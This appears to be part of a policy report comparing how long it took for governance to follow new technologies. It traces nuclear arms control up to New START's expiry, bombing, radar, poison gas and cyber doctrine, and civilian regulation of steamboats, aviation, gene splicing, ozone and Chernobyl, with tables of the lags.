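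Limits on long-range weapons lasted somewhat longer. *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), by Outlook India, traces them from START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, to New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010. New START allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also allowed up to 18 inspections a year, in which each country's officers could look at the other's missiles. In 1963, Washington and Moscow had argued over three visits to earthquake sites.

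Those visits stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and did not resume after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In 2021 the Biden administration extended the treaty for five years without conditions. According to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, some experts, among them the diplomat Victoria Nuland, had wanted a shorter extension, conditional on Russia negotiating over weapons the treaty didn't cover. The treaty allowed no further extension and expired in February 2026.

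Russia had offered to keep to the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'best' became the enemy of the good") that Washington had shown no interest because it wanted a better agreement that included China. Its source said the two countries were not discussing the subject. On 28 September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have started "yesterday" and that he expected them to take a long time, as DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*. In October he called the lack of any treaty extremely dangerous and said Russia would want British and French weapons considered too, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* ("Russia warns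 of a dangerous gap").

China says its arsenal is too small to join arms control talks with the United States and Russia. Those two countries own about 86 percent of the world's warheads, so a freeze would keep China a distant third, and equal numbers would require either enormous cuts by the other two or a Chinese buildup. The Soviet Union had a similar reason to refuse the American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946.

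Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026. In *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Blinova (2026) reported that the three leaders agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Even if this one party's account is accurate, the statement about nuclear war dates from 1985 and does not limit any weapons.

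The usual explanation for this decline is that arms control lost its purpose when the Cold War ended. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) disputes that the decline was inevitable and blames the choices of policy experts, including those who think a government should maximize its own power without legal restraints. The American withdrawal of 2002 supports this view, since no crisis forced it. The end of New START is harder to attribute to such choices, because by 2026 the war in Ukraine and the growth of China's arsenal would have made any replacement difficult.

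Formal limits have also lapsed before. The interim agreement expired in October 1977, and no treaty limiting long-range forces replaced it until START I took effect in December 1994. For much of that time, the two sides kept roughly to the old or unratified limits because each expected the other to do so. Rivals can therefore get through a period without legal limits, but Russia and the United States had no such understanding in 2026.

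By this report's test, parts of the framework settled. The test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA have outlasted the Soviet Union and many changes of government, although North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb. The ABM Treaty also met the test for most of its thirty years, until one of its two main parties stopped accepting its basic premises. Limits on the superpowers' own long-range weapons never settled, because every one was temporary and each replacement reopened the argument about what to count. START I and New START lasted longest, at 15 years each.

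## Aircraft, chemical weapons and cyber operations

Strategists studying aircraft, poison gas and cyber operations had much more evidence than nuclear strategists, because governments used all three repeatedly against opponents who could respond. Sometimes they used this evidence to develop workable ideas within a few years. In other cases, people with a theory to defend misread it.

### The theory of strategic bombing

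In November 1911 an Italian pilot threw four small bombs at Ottoman positions in Libya. By 1918 armed forces had tried nearly every modern use of aircraft and had doctrine for each, according to the historian Tami Davis Biddle's *Air Power and Warfare* (Strategic Studies Institute, US Army War College, 2019). Reconnaissance, fighting for control of the air and directing artillery fire went from experiment to routine in about four years, because pilots and gunners could see each day what had worked.

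Long-range bombing was tested much less. Germany bombed Britain with large aircraft from 1917, but it had few of them and their crews could not navigate or aim well. British officials and writers had expected workers, women and Jews to panic. The Strategic Studies Institute monograph finds that the public was indignant and demanded better defenses and retaliation, and that many officials mistook this reaction for panic.

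Giulio Douhet, an Italian officer, built a theory of victory on that kind of fear in *The Command of the Air* (1921). He thought nothing on the ground could stop an aircraft, and compared anti-aircraft fire to shooting muskets into the air and occasionally hitting a swallow. An air force that won command of the air would attack cities with explosives, incendiaries and gas until the population made its government ask for terms. He expected such wars to be short. Sir Hugh Trenchard, the head of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), expected a slower collapse. In a memorandum of May 1928, he argued that heavy bombing would make the enemy's public demand protection, so the enemy would move aircraft from attack to defense and fall steadily further behind.

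American instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School concentrated on the enemy's economy. According to The Strategy Bridge's *Much Ado About Strategic Bombardment?*, they wanted to find a bottleneck whose destruction would halt production.

All these theories assumed that bombers could reach a target, find it and destroy it, and that the loss would change the enemy's behavior. The RAF tested very little of this in peacetime. Sir Edgar Ludlow-Hewitt, who took over Bomber Command in 1937, warned that his crews could operate only in fair weather.

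The Second World War tested all of those assumptions. The first rigorous evaluation of British bombing, the Butt Report of August 1941, compared crews' claims with photographs. It found that only about one crew in five was getting within five miles of its target (Biddle 2002, *Rhetoric and Reality in Air Warfare*). Bomber Command needed better navigation equipment. In the meantime, it needed targets its crews could hit at night, so from February 1942 it concentrated on whole cities.

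American bombers attacked by day to be more accurate. In 1943 they bombed the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt twice, losing 60 aircraft each time. German industry dispersed its machines, used up stocks and found substitutes. According to The Strategy Bridge, Biddle argues that the American campaign ended as imprecise area bombing, not very different from the British one.

German war production kept rising until the middle of 1944, and bombing killed several hundred thousand German civilians without causing an uprising. Some raids did work, such as those on synthetic oil plants, which cut Germany's production of aviation fuel by more than nine-tenths between April and September 1944, after long-range fighters had beaten the German air force early that year. The theorists were right that control of the air would be enormously valuable, but wrong about how bombing would win a war and how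 soon. Air forces had a doctrine of strategic bombing by 1928 but no good evidence about it until 1941, thirty years after the first bombs fell on Libya.

Governments did even worse at regulating bombing. At The Hague in 1899 they banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years, but several great powers refused to renew the ban in 1907. In 1923 lawyers drafted rules for air warfare, but no government adopted them. The world disarmament conference that opened in 1932 considered abolishing bombers, but delegates could not work out how to stop a country from converting airliners into bombers, and Britain wanted to keep bombing rebels in its empire. States finally banned area bombing of cities in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States signed but never ratified.

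### Radar and the defense of Britain

In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a senior British minister, told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". He wanted to encourage limits on bombing, but he mostly alarmed the public. In the RAF's 1934 exercise, fighters intercepted only two of every five attacking aircraft. That November, a government committee calculated that fighters needed 16 minutes of warning against bombers flying at 250 miles per hour. A bomber at that speed covers about 67 miles in 16 minutes, which is farther than any observer on the coast could see or hear.

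*The Strategy of the Boffins* (Cortes, 2026) describes what followed. In January 1935 the Air Ministry set up a committee of scientists under the chemist Henry Tizard. It asked the radio engineer Robert Watson-Watt whether a death ray was possible. His assistant Arnold Wilkins calculated that it was not, but he remembered that Post Office engineers had noticed passing aircraft disturbing their radio signals. A transmitter could send out radio waves, a receiver could pick up the faint echo from an aircraft, and the time the echo took to return would give the distance. In February, Watson-Watt demonstrated the principle with a real bomber, and the ministry gave him £10,000. By July his team could detect aircraft 40 miles away.

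In December 1935 the government approved £60,000 for the first five stations. Watson-Watt followed what he called "the cult of the imperfect" and used ordinary components where he could, to have something working soon. Twenty stations were operating by September 1939, and they had cost about £10 million.

Tizard also saw that detecting bombers would not help unless fighters could reach them. In 1936, before the first station was finished, he started exercises at Biggin Hill airfield in which ground controllers practiced directing fighters toward bombers by radio. Scientists measured the results and the controllers tried again. By the end of the year the RAF believed it could intercept 90 percent of daylight raids that kept to a constant height.

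Germany lost almost 2,000 aircraft in the Battle of Britain, from July to October 1940, and the RAF lost about 1,500, according to Cortes. Radar let the RAF keep its fighters on the ground until it knew where to send them. The stations faced the sea and could not track raiders that had crossed the coast, so human observers took over. The radar was also not accurate enough to guide fighters to bombers at night, and Germany went on to bomb British cities at night for months.

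### Why some forces adapted faster

The lag from demonstration to working network was four and a half years, one of the shortest in military history. Scholars disagree about who deserves the credit. Small Wars Journal describes the two best-known theories. Barry Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, finds that innovation comes mainly from civilian leaders who impose it on their armed forces, usually when foreign threats grow. Stephen Rosen, in *Winning the Next War*, finds that it comes from competition within a service. In his account, senior officers with a new idea of how to win create careers for younger officers who practice it.

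British air defense supports both theories. Trenchard's successors wanted bombers, but in December 1937 Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister coordinating defense, insisted on giving priority to fighters because they were cheaper and he thought the RAF's first job was to stop Germany from winning quickly. The Strategy Bridge's *Innovation Determinants of the World’s First Integrated Air Defense System* calls the change "a colossal shift". But much of the system existed by 1918. London had observers who telephoned reports to a central room, where officers plotted raids on a map and sent up fighters. Air Marshal Hugh Dowding, who had supported radar from the beginning, fitted it into this older system. Counting from the German raids of 1917, Britain's air defense took 22 years to develop.

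Aircraft carriers fit Rosen's account better. The US Navy kept control of its own aviation and put aviators in command of its carriers, so a young pilot could hope to become an admiral. In Britain, the RAF controlled naval aviation for most of the interwar period, and few senior naval officers knew much about flying.

Williamson Murray and Allan Millett's collection *Military Innovation in the Interwar Period* (1996) puts more weight on whether a service had a specific problem and tested its answers honestly. Germany's army began a large study of its experience in the First World War soon after the armistice, while the British Army waited until 1932. Germany had good radar by 1939, in some respects better than Britain's, but its air force was preparing to attack and did not build a comparable radar-based air defense system until British bombers forced it to. The emphasis on specific problems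 and honest testing best explains why the RAF adapted quickly in defense but slowly in bombing. The RAF could find out within an hour, in an exercise over Kent, whether a fighter had met a bomber, but it had no way to test in peacetime whether the people of Berlin would demand peace.

### The ban on gas that came too early

In July 1899, at the same conference that banned bombs from balloons, governments promised not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". No army had such shells. Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American naval delegate, refused to support the ban because nobody could yet know whether the weapon would be decisive, or crueler than existing weapons. Germany, France and later Britain accepted the ban.

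On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened almost 6,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas over the French lines. German officials argued that the 1899 Hague declaration on asphyxiating gases covered only projectiles, not cylinders. Britain used chlorine five months later, and soon both sides were firing gas shells, which the declaration plainly forbade. Gas killed perhaps 90,000 soldiers by 1918 and injured about a million more.

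Armies took about two years to learn what gas was useful for. A cloud released from cylinders depended on the wind and rarely won much ground, and masks improved quickly. By 1917 German gunners were mixing gas with high explosive to force enemy artillerymen into masks and slow their firing, and they did this on a huge scale in the offensive of March 1918.

The Geneva Protocol of June 1925 banned the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war, however they were delivered, but it let countries make and store gas. Many governments joined on condition that they could retaliate in kind, so for them it was only a promise not to use gas first. Italy, a party to the protocol, used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan, which had signed but not ratified, used gas in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate in kind. Germany, Britain and the United States all had large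 stocks in the Second World War but did not use them against one another on the battlefield, even though the United States had not ratified the protocol.

This record suggests that fear of retaliation did more than the law to restrain the use of gas. The political scientist Richard Price gives the law more credit. He argues that the 1899 declaration marked gas as a separate and illegitimate kind of weapon before anyone had used it, which made it easier to condemn afterward and harder for generals to treat as ordinary. If he is right, the early ban helped the later one even though it did not prevent the gas attack at Ypres in 1915.

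Governments agreed to ban the possession of biological weapons in 1972 but could not do the same for chemical ones, mainly because they disagreed about inspections. A factory that makes pesticide or ink can also make ingredients for nerve or mustard agents. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections at short notice almost anywhere. The Soviet Union rejected this until 1987, when Mikhail Gorbachev's government accepted the principle. Iraq's use of gas against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s showed that the 1925 Geneva Protocol alone was too weak.

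The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. Its members must declare and destroy their stocks and admit inspectors to military sites and chemical plants. In July 2023, the United States destroyed the last of the stocks that members had declared. The convention has 193 parties and counts as settled by this report's test, but some governments still cheat. Syria joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus and promised to give up its chemical weapons, but later used gas again.

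### When did cyber conflict begin?

A cyber operation exploits flaws in software, or the mistakes of people who use it, to get into a computer network. The attacker can then copy information, shut the network down or damage the machines it controls. In 2011 Nye wrote that people had been studying cyber strategy for about as long as they had been studying nuclear strategy by 1960, but that their ideas were only about as developed as those on nuclear strategy in 1950. Analysts had not worked out what offense, deterrence, escalation and arms control meant for computer networks, or how these fit into a national strategy.

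The year 1960 came 15 years after the first atomic bomb, so Nye's comparison implies that the cyber era began around 1996, when web browsers were spreading. At the end of the same article, however, he noted that the Web was two decades old and asked whether cooperation might be near, as it had been at that point in the nuclear era. In The Huffington Post's *Is Cybersecurity Like Arms Control?* (2015), he still compared cyber strategy to nuclear strategy in the 1950s and described the problem as "nearing" two decades old. In his 2017 Project Syndicate column, he counted from the late 1990s and put cooperation at "about the two-decade mark". His estimate of about two decades thus changed little over six years.

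Robert Axelrod counted from either 2007 or 2010. In 2007 a flood of internet traffic disabled Estonian banks, newspapers and government websites during a dispute with Russia. In 2010 researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program that had damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant and is widely attributed to the United States and Israel. Adding Axelrod's 15 years to these dates means the basics of cyber strategy should have been clear by 2022 or 2025.

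The Atlantic Council's *The Lessons of Cyber Conflict History, So Far…* (2013) begins its history of cyber conflict in 1986, when hackers linked to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, were breaking into American military networks. It criticizes the US Army for teaching its new specialists that the main threat before 2007 had been mere "noise". It counts seven "wake-up calls" between the 1980s and 2010 that shocked American officials, who then forgot them. An Air Force officer reported in 1979 that teams testing computer security could easily get any information they wanted, and a tester at the National Security Agency said much the same in 2008.

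Counting from 1986 makes American strategists look very slow, but attacks then could do much less damage because few power stations, hospitals or banks depended on a public network. The late 1990s seem the best starting point for measuring how long governments took to respond to a serious danger, and 1986 for measuring how long they had to learn from experience.

### From deterrence to persistent engagement

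American officials first modeled cyber strategy on nuclear deterrence. In *Cyber Threats, Nuclear Analogies?*, Miller argues that the model fits only partly. Cyber attacks are routine, most are too small to justify war, and a government cannot destroy an opponent's ability to attack when any laptop in any country might be used. He expected the argument over cyber strategy to last years.

Retaliation is also hard to threaten convincingly. A government can parade a missile and still use it later, but if it reveals the software flaw it plans to exploit, its opponent can fix the flaw within days. A routine update may also remove a flaw that is still secret.

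Nye thought deterrence could work in other ways. Good defenses and quick recovery would make attacks less worthwhile, even when the victim did not know who was responsible. China would also hurt itself if it wrecked the American economy, because the two countries traded with each other. The Atlantic Council argued that deterrence was already working, because the most capable countries spied on and sabotaged one another but did not launch all-out attacks.

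Nye and the Atlantic Council disagreed about the speed of cyber conflict. Nye contrasted the 30 minutes of warning before a nuclear attack with the 300 milliseconds a computer might have to stop malicious software. He concluded that governments would have to agree in advance on rules for automated responses. The Atlantic Council replied that single intrusions were fast but important conflicts lasted weeks or months, so a military that planned for instant counterattack would be poorly prepared for a long conflict. The larger conflicts so far support the Atlantic Council's view, although milliseconds matter to the defender of a single network.

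The US policy of deterrence left smaller cyberattacks unanswered. In 2015 the Pentagon's cyber strategy still relied on deterrence and restraint, and a critic in The Cipher Brief complained that American officials had wrongly assumed opponents would show restraint in return. By then Chinese hackers had taken the personnel records of some 21 million people from the US government, and in 2016 Russian intelligence stole and released Democratic Party emails during the presidential election.

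In 2017 the political scientists Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argued that deterrence was the wrong model for cyber conflict, which never stopped. An opponent could gain a great deal through thousands of intrusions, each too minor to provoke a war. In 2018 US Cyber Command adopted their alternative, persistent engagement, in which American operators stay in constant contact with opponents below the level of war. They enter foreign networks to watch attackers prepare, disrupt some of their operations and publish the attackers' tools so that others can block them. That September the Pentagon called part of this "defending forward". American newspapers later reported that on the day of the 2018 congressional elections Cyber Command had cut off internet access at a Russian company that spread political propaganda.

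Critics feared that constant intrusions would lead to escalation, and allied governments worried about American operators working on servers in their countries. Nobody has shown that persistent engagement either caused a war or made opponents give up. In December 2020 investigators found that Russian spies had entered the networks of American government departments through an update to widely used software. In 2023 Microsoft and several governments reported that Chinese hackers were inside American water, power and transport networks, apparently preparing to disrupt them in a crisis.

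Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was the closest yet to a test of cyber operations in a large war. An hour before the invasion, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Later cyber attacks did damage, but missiles did far more. These events fit two of the Atlantic Council's 2013 findings, that physical conflict brings cyber conflict with it and that cyber attacks tend to be widespread or lasting but not both.

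Axelrod's estimate of 15 years was too long for American doctrine, which arrived after 8 or 11 years, depending on which of his start dates is used. The doctrine's approach survived a change of government, as the Biden administration kept it in its 2023 strategy. But Axelrod was too optimistic about the basics of cyber strategy. By 2025 the main powers had no shared understanding of what deters a cyber attack or how far an attack can go before it becomes an act of war, and AI systems able to carry out attacks were making both questions harder.

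### Rules that everyone accepts and many break

In 1998 Russia first asked the United Nations to take up the security of information networks. It wanted a treaty, while the United States thought that nobody could verify one and that authoritarian governments would use it to justify censorship. In 2013 a group of experts from 15 countries, including Russia, the United States and China, agreed that international law applies to what states do in cyberspace. In July 2015 a larger group agreed on eleven voluntary norms, including that states should not damage other countries' critical infrastructure in peacetime or knowingly let criminals launch attacks from their territory.

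That December, Russian hackers cut the power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine. The next UN group ended in 2017 without a report, partly because members disagreed over whether a state may respond to a cyber attack in self-defense. In 2021 a working group open to every UN member endorsed the eleven norms. In July 2025 its successor agreed to set up a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, due to first meet in 2026, but the norms remained voluntary.

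Nye was roughly right about the date. The norms of 2015 came 17 years after Russia's first proposal in 1998. His advice to begin by cooperating against criminals and terrorists, whom all major powers might want to stop, has worked less well. European governments concluded a convention on cybercrime in 2001, but Russia and China refused to join. In January 2022, at Washington's request, Russia arrested members of a gang that had extorted money from American companies, but cooperation largely stopped when Russia invaded Ukraine a month later. The UN adopted its own cybercrime convention in December 2024, but it needs 40 ratifications to take effect, and human rights groups fear that governments will use it against dissidents.

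Bilateral deals have also had mixed results. Miller lists a Russian-Chinese agreement from May 2015 and an American-Chinese statement from that September, in which both countries promised not to steal trade secrets to help their own companies. Security firms saw Chinese theft fall for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

By this report's test, the UN norms are not settled. Governments have kept reaffirming them through several crises, but no treaty makes them binding and some of the main actors break them.

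### How the waits compare

The table gives the years from each start date to the first influential idea, the first official doctrine and the first lasting agreement or set of norms. It includes the nuclear case for comparison and three start dates for cyber operations.

| Technology and start date | Idea | Doctrine | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic bombing, 1911 | Douhet, 1921: 10 | RAF memorandum, 1928: 17 | Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, 1977: 66 |
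| Radar-directed air defense, 1935 | Biggin Hill exercises, 1936: 1 | Working network, 1939: 4 | None |
| Poison gas, 1915 | Gas in support of artillery, 1917: 2 | German offensive, 1918: 3 | Ban on use, 1925: 10; ban on possession, 1993: 78 |
| Cyber operations, 1986 | Persistent engagement, 2017: 31 | US policy, 2018: 32 | UN norms, 2015: 29 |
| Cyber operations, 1998 | 19 | 20 | 17 |
| Cyber operations, 2007 | 10 | 11 | 8 |
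| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Brodie, 1946: 1 | Dependable second-strike force, mid-1960s: about 20 | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963: 18 |

Evidence from use probably explains most of the difference in how long ideas and doctrine took to develop. Gunners and fighter controllers got that evidence almost at once. Cyber defenders have had more practice than either group, but mostly against spies and thieves, and Nye points out that companies often hide intrusions to protect their reputations.

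It is easy to tell who carried out a bombing raid, and it was usually easy to tell who used gas on a battlefield. Attributing a cyberattack is often possible but slow. The Atlantic Council thinks the responsible country is generally obvious from the political crisis around an attack. Proving responsibility in public is harder. Hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea planted clues pointing to North Korea, and investigators needed time to trace the attack to Russian military intelligence.

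Two governments could settle most questions about long-range nuclear weapons, while cyber conflict also involves criminal gangs and private companies, and the companies usually own the networks under attack. But a large number of actors does not rule out a strict agreement, since almost every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Whether governments can verify compliance seems to matter most for arms agreements. Governments could count missile silos by satellite, and inspectors can weigh stocks of mustard gas and watch workers burn them. The ban on chemical weapons moved forward once governments accepted intrusive inspections. Miller doubts that cyber arms control can work this way, because there are too few objects to count and an inspector could not show that a country had no hostile software. He expects more from measures such as hotlines and consultations, which help governments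 avoid misunderstandings without searching each other's computers.

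## Civilian technologies, from steamboats to gene splicing

A government can regulate a civilian technology without a rival's consent, but regulation can still take longer than the first nuclear treaties did. Steamboats carried American passengers for 45 years before Congress passed a safety law that worked. Biologists, however, had official guidelines for gene splicing within three years of the first experiments, although no one had died from it.

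### Too early to know, too late to change

The best-known explanation for slow regulation is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in a 1980 book. Early in a technology's life, nobody can predict its social effects, so "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that controlling it is expensive and slow. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes this difficulty to politics, because people who have come to depend on a technology will fight to keep it as it is.

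The "pacing problem" is a simpler complaint than Collingridge's dilemma. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defines it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as technology moving faster than governance. The two ideas call for different remedies, though Technology Liberation Front treats them as nearly the same. Faster lawmaking would help with a pacing problem but would not resolve Collingridge's dilemma, because a legislature that acted sooner would know less about the harm. Regulators sometimes wait for that reason, and American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged, Part 1* defends some of this delay as planned and constructive.

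### Steamboats: a weak law and a strong one

Robert Fulton started a steamboat service on the Hudson River in 1807. A boiler could burst when its water ran low and the fire overheated the bare iron. Most explosions happened at or near docks, because early pumps ran off the main shaft and stopped feeding the boiler whenever the boat stopped. Boatmen knew that low water was dangerous but not why, and one popular theory was that the water turned into explosive hydrogen.

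*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the early federal debates as a series of reactions to spectacular accidents. In 1824 the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbor and killed 13 people, but a bill in the House of Representatives did not become law. After an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved the theory that hydrogen caused the explosions. Alabama had passed an inspection law in 1826 and other states followed, but these laws covered only travel within each state (*The Future Of An Explosion*, Invention & Technology).

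A House committee drafted a much tougher bill in 1832. According to Mashaw's *Administration and "The Democracy"* (2008), the bill would have required inspectors to test each boiler every three months by filling it with water at three times its working pressure. The committee doubted that Congress knew enough to regulate boats and did little to promote the bill, which never passed.

In early 1838 the Senate passed a weaker bill at President Van Buren's urging. That April the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. The House then acted too, and the bill became law in July. The act required district judges to appoint "skilled and competent" inspectors, but it did not define a safe boiler or require a pressure test. The boat's owner paid the inspector five dollars for examining the hull and five for the boiler. Inspectors competed for these fees, and a captain could choose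 a lenient inspector anywhere along his route. Negligent crews could also be charged with manslaughter under the act, but juries were reluctant to convict. Mashaw reports 18 federal prosecutions in ten years and nine convictions, with most of the penalties later reduced or cancelled.

A Senate committee proposed much of the remedy in 1840. Shipowners protested that steamboats were getting safer and that sailing ships lost far more lives. In 1848 Edmund Burke, the commissioner of patents, collected complaints about the inspectors and recommended training and licensing engineers. His report also spread the Franklin Institute's findings, since the government printed 10,000 copies of it, while the original study had a separate printing of only 500.

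Congress finally rewrote the law on 30 August 1852. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) points out that this was 33 days after the loss of the *Henry Clay*, which had been racing another boat on the Hudson with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats. But the Senate committee had proposed many of the technical provisions twelve years earlier. Inspectors now received salaries, and they had to test boilers every year at one and a half times their working pressure and license pilots and engineers. A board of nine supervising inspectors wrote further rules, and it met three times before its first annual meeting to fill gaps in the statute.

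By then the owners' resistance had weakened. Owners on the western rivers wanted the government to pay for inspections, and the act also dropped the 1838 rule that treated any explosion as evidence of negligence. Eastern owners mostly remained opposed.

The owners had been right that boats were getting safer. On the western rivers, explosions fell by four-fifths before the second law, in 1852, from about 4.4 per 100 million person-miles in 1825–29 to 0.9 in 1847–51, based on averages of yearly figures from Langlois and colleagues. They attribute this mainly to better machinery and management. But the 1852 law helped too. From 1853 to 1860 the explosion rate averaged a little over a third of the rate projected from the earlier trend, while the 1838 law had no detectable effect. New pumps that kept working at the dock were spreading at about the same time and may explain some of the improvement.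 However, when the analysts tested 1848 and 1850 as the turning point instead, they found no significant change.

Their data also cast doubt on some of the standard casualty figures. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, counts seven explosions and more than 700 deaths in the eight months before the act. Their rates for the western rivers imply about 16 explosions and 240 deaths in all of 1852, so the figure of 700 deaths is probably too high or includes other waters and other kinds of accident.

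Even the stronger law did not prevent the worst American maritime disaster. In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi with a badly repaired boiler and more than 2,400 people aboard, killing over 1,700. Congress took six more years to create a centralized inspection service with the power to limit passenger numbers.

### Aviation: the industry asks for rules

The Wright brothers flew in December 1903. European governments met in Paris in 1910 to write common rules, partly because German balloons kept landing in France. They agreed on most of the technical text, but Britain and some others would not promise to let foreign aircraft fly over their territory as freely as their own. The First World War settled the disagreement, because governments had seen what an enemy could do from the air. The Paris Convention of October 1919 gave each country sovereignty over its own airspace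 and reused much of the 1910 draft. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it.

American pilots could therefore still fly without a federal license. Stunt flyers crashed often, and more than thirty pilots died flying the mail for the Post Office between 1918 and 1927. According to a reader's comment on *Regulatory lags for new technology [2013 notes]*, aviation companies pressed for federal safety rules because they believed the public would not trust air travel without them. Opponents disliked government interference or wanted to leave the matter to the states. In September 1925 a Navy airship broke up over Ohio and killed 14 men, and a few days later President Coolidge appointed a board to study aviation. In May 1926 the Air Commerce Act made the Commerce Department responsible for licensing pilots and certifying aircraft.

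The same comment puts the lag at 23 years for the United States and 17 or 18 for Britain and the Soviet Union. But in 1911 Britain passed an act that let the government ban flying over certain areas, and Connecticut began registering aircraft and licensing pilots. The first laws thus took about eight years, and a full system of safety regulation took about twice that or more.

Governments drew up the Chicago Convention of December 1944 to set rules before civilian air traffic resumed, not in response to a crash. The war had produced long-range transport aircraft and airfields around the world. The United States wanted airlines to compete freely, while Britain wanted an international body to share out routes. The 52 countries that signed left most commercial rights to later deals between pairs of governments, but they agreed on a permanent organization, now with 193 members, to set technical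 standards.

### Gene splicing: rules before any harm

In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, two biologists in California, inserted foreign genes into bacteria, which copied the genes as they multiplied. This technique, recombinant DNA, could lead to cheap medicines, but it might also let a human gut bacterium carry the genes of a cancer virus out of the laboratory.

The researchers working on gene splicing raised the alarm themselves. Paul Berg of Stanford had already postponed a gene-splicing experiment after a colleague objected. In July 1974 a committee he led asked biologists everywhere to stop the riskiest work, and as far as anyone knows they did. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They decided that most experiments could resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria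 that could not survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much American biology, had set up an advisory committee in October 1974, and in June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that its grant recipients had to follow.

Some biologists, including James Watson, came to think the danger was imaginary. Others thought the guidelines were too lax, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended some experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months. Congress considered several bills but passed none.

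Gene splicing had not yet reached the stage at which Collingridge expected a technology to become hard to control, because few laboratories could do it and almost nobody made money from it. Genentech, the first major company built on the technique, opened only in April 1976. The biologists still had to guess at the risks, and they assumed that the guidelines would change. NIH began relaxing them in 1978.

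### Ozone and Chernobyl: agreements between governments

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules because the reactions do not use it up. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

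DuPont, the largest CFC producer, wanted more proof. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but several European governments, which had producers of their own, resisted international limits. Britain at first considered the problem greatly exaggerated, according to an excerpt from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to cuts. That May, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. DuPont accepted the idea of international limits in 1986, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which aimed to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

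It is hard to say how much the ozone hole contributed. When the negotiators finished, scientists had not firmly established that CFCs caused it, though the hole surely made the danger easier to imagine. Sunstein gives more weight to self-interest. American officials had calculated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States even if no other country cut them, so they did not have to worry much about others cheating.

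The two Chernobyl conventions followed a much more obvious disaster. A Soviet reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and about 30 workers and firefighters died within a few months. A later assessment by UN agencies and the affected governments projected up to 4,000 deaths from radiation among the most exposed people, though other estimates are much higher. The Soviet government said nothing in public until Swedish instruments had detected the fallout two days after the explosion. In May Mikhail Gorbachev called for an international warning system, which West Germany and other governments also wanted. Experts met at the IAEA that summer, and on 26 September, five months after the accident, the agency's members adopted one convention on early notification and another on emergency assistance.

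The experts could work from voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. The conventions also required little. Governments had to report a civilian accident that might affect other countries, but reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon was optional. No government had to change a reactor. An international convention on reactor safety took until 1994, and it has no penalties.

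### What disasters do

| Rule | Start of the clock | Lag | Harm before the rule | What already existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat act, 1838 | First service, 1807 | 31 years | *Moselle*, about 150 deaths | A weak Senate bill |
| Steamboat act, 1852 | First service, 1807 | 45 years | Thousands of deaths | Senate proposals of 1840 |
| Paris Convention, 1919 | First flight, 1903 | 16 years | A world war | Draft of 1910 |
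| US Air Commerce Act, 1926 | First flight, 1903 | 23 years | Frequent crashes | Foreign and state laws |
| Chicago Convention, 1944 | First flight, 1903 | 41 years | No single disaster | Paris Convention |
| NIH guidelines, 1976 | First experiments, 1973 | 3 years | None known | Expert committees |
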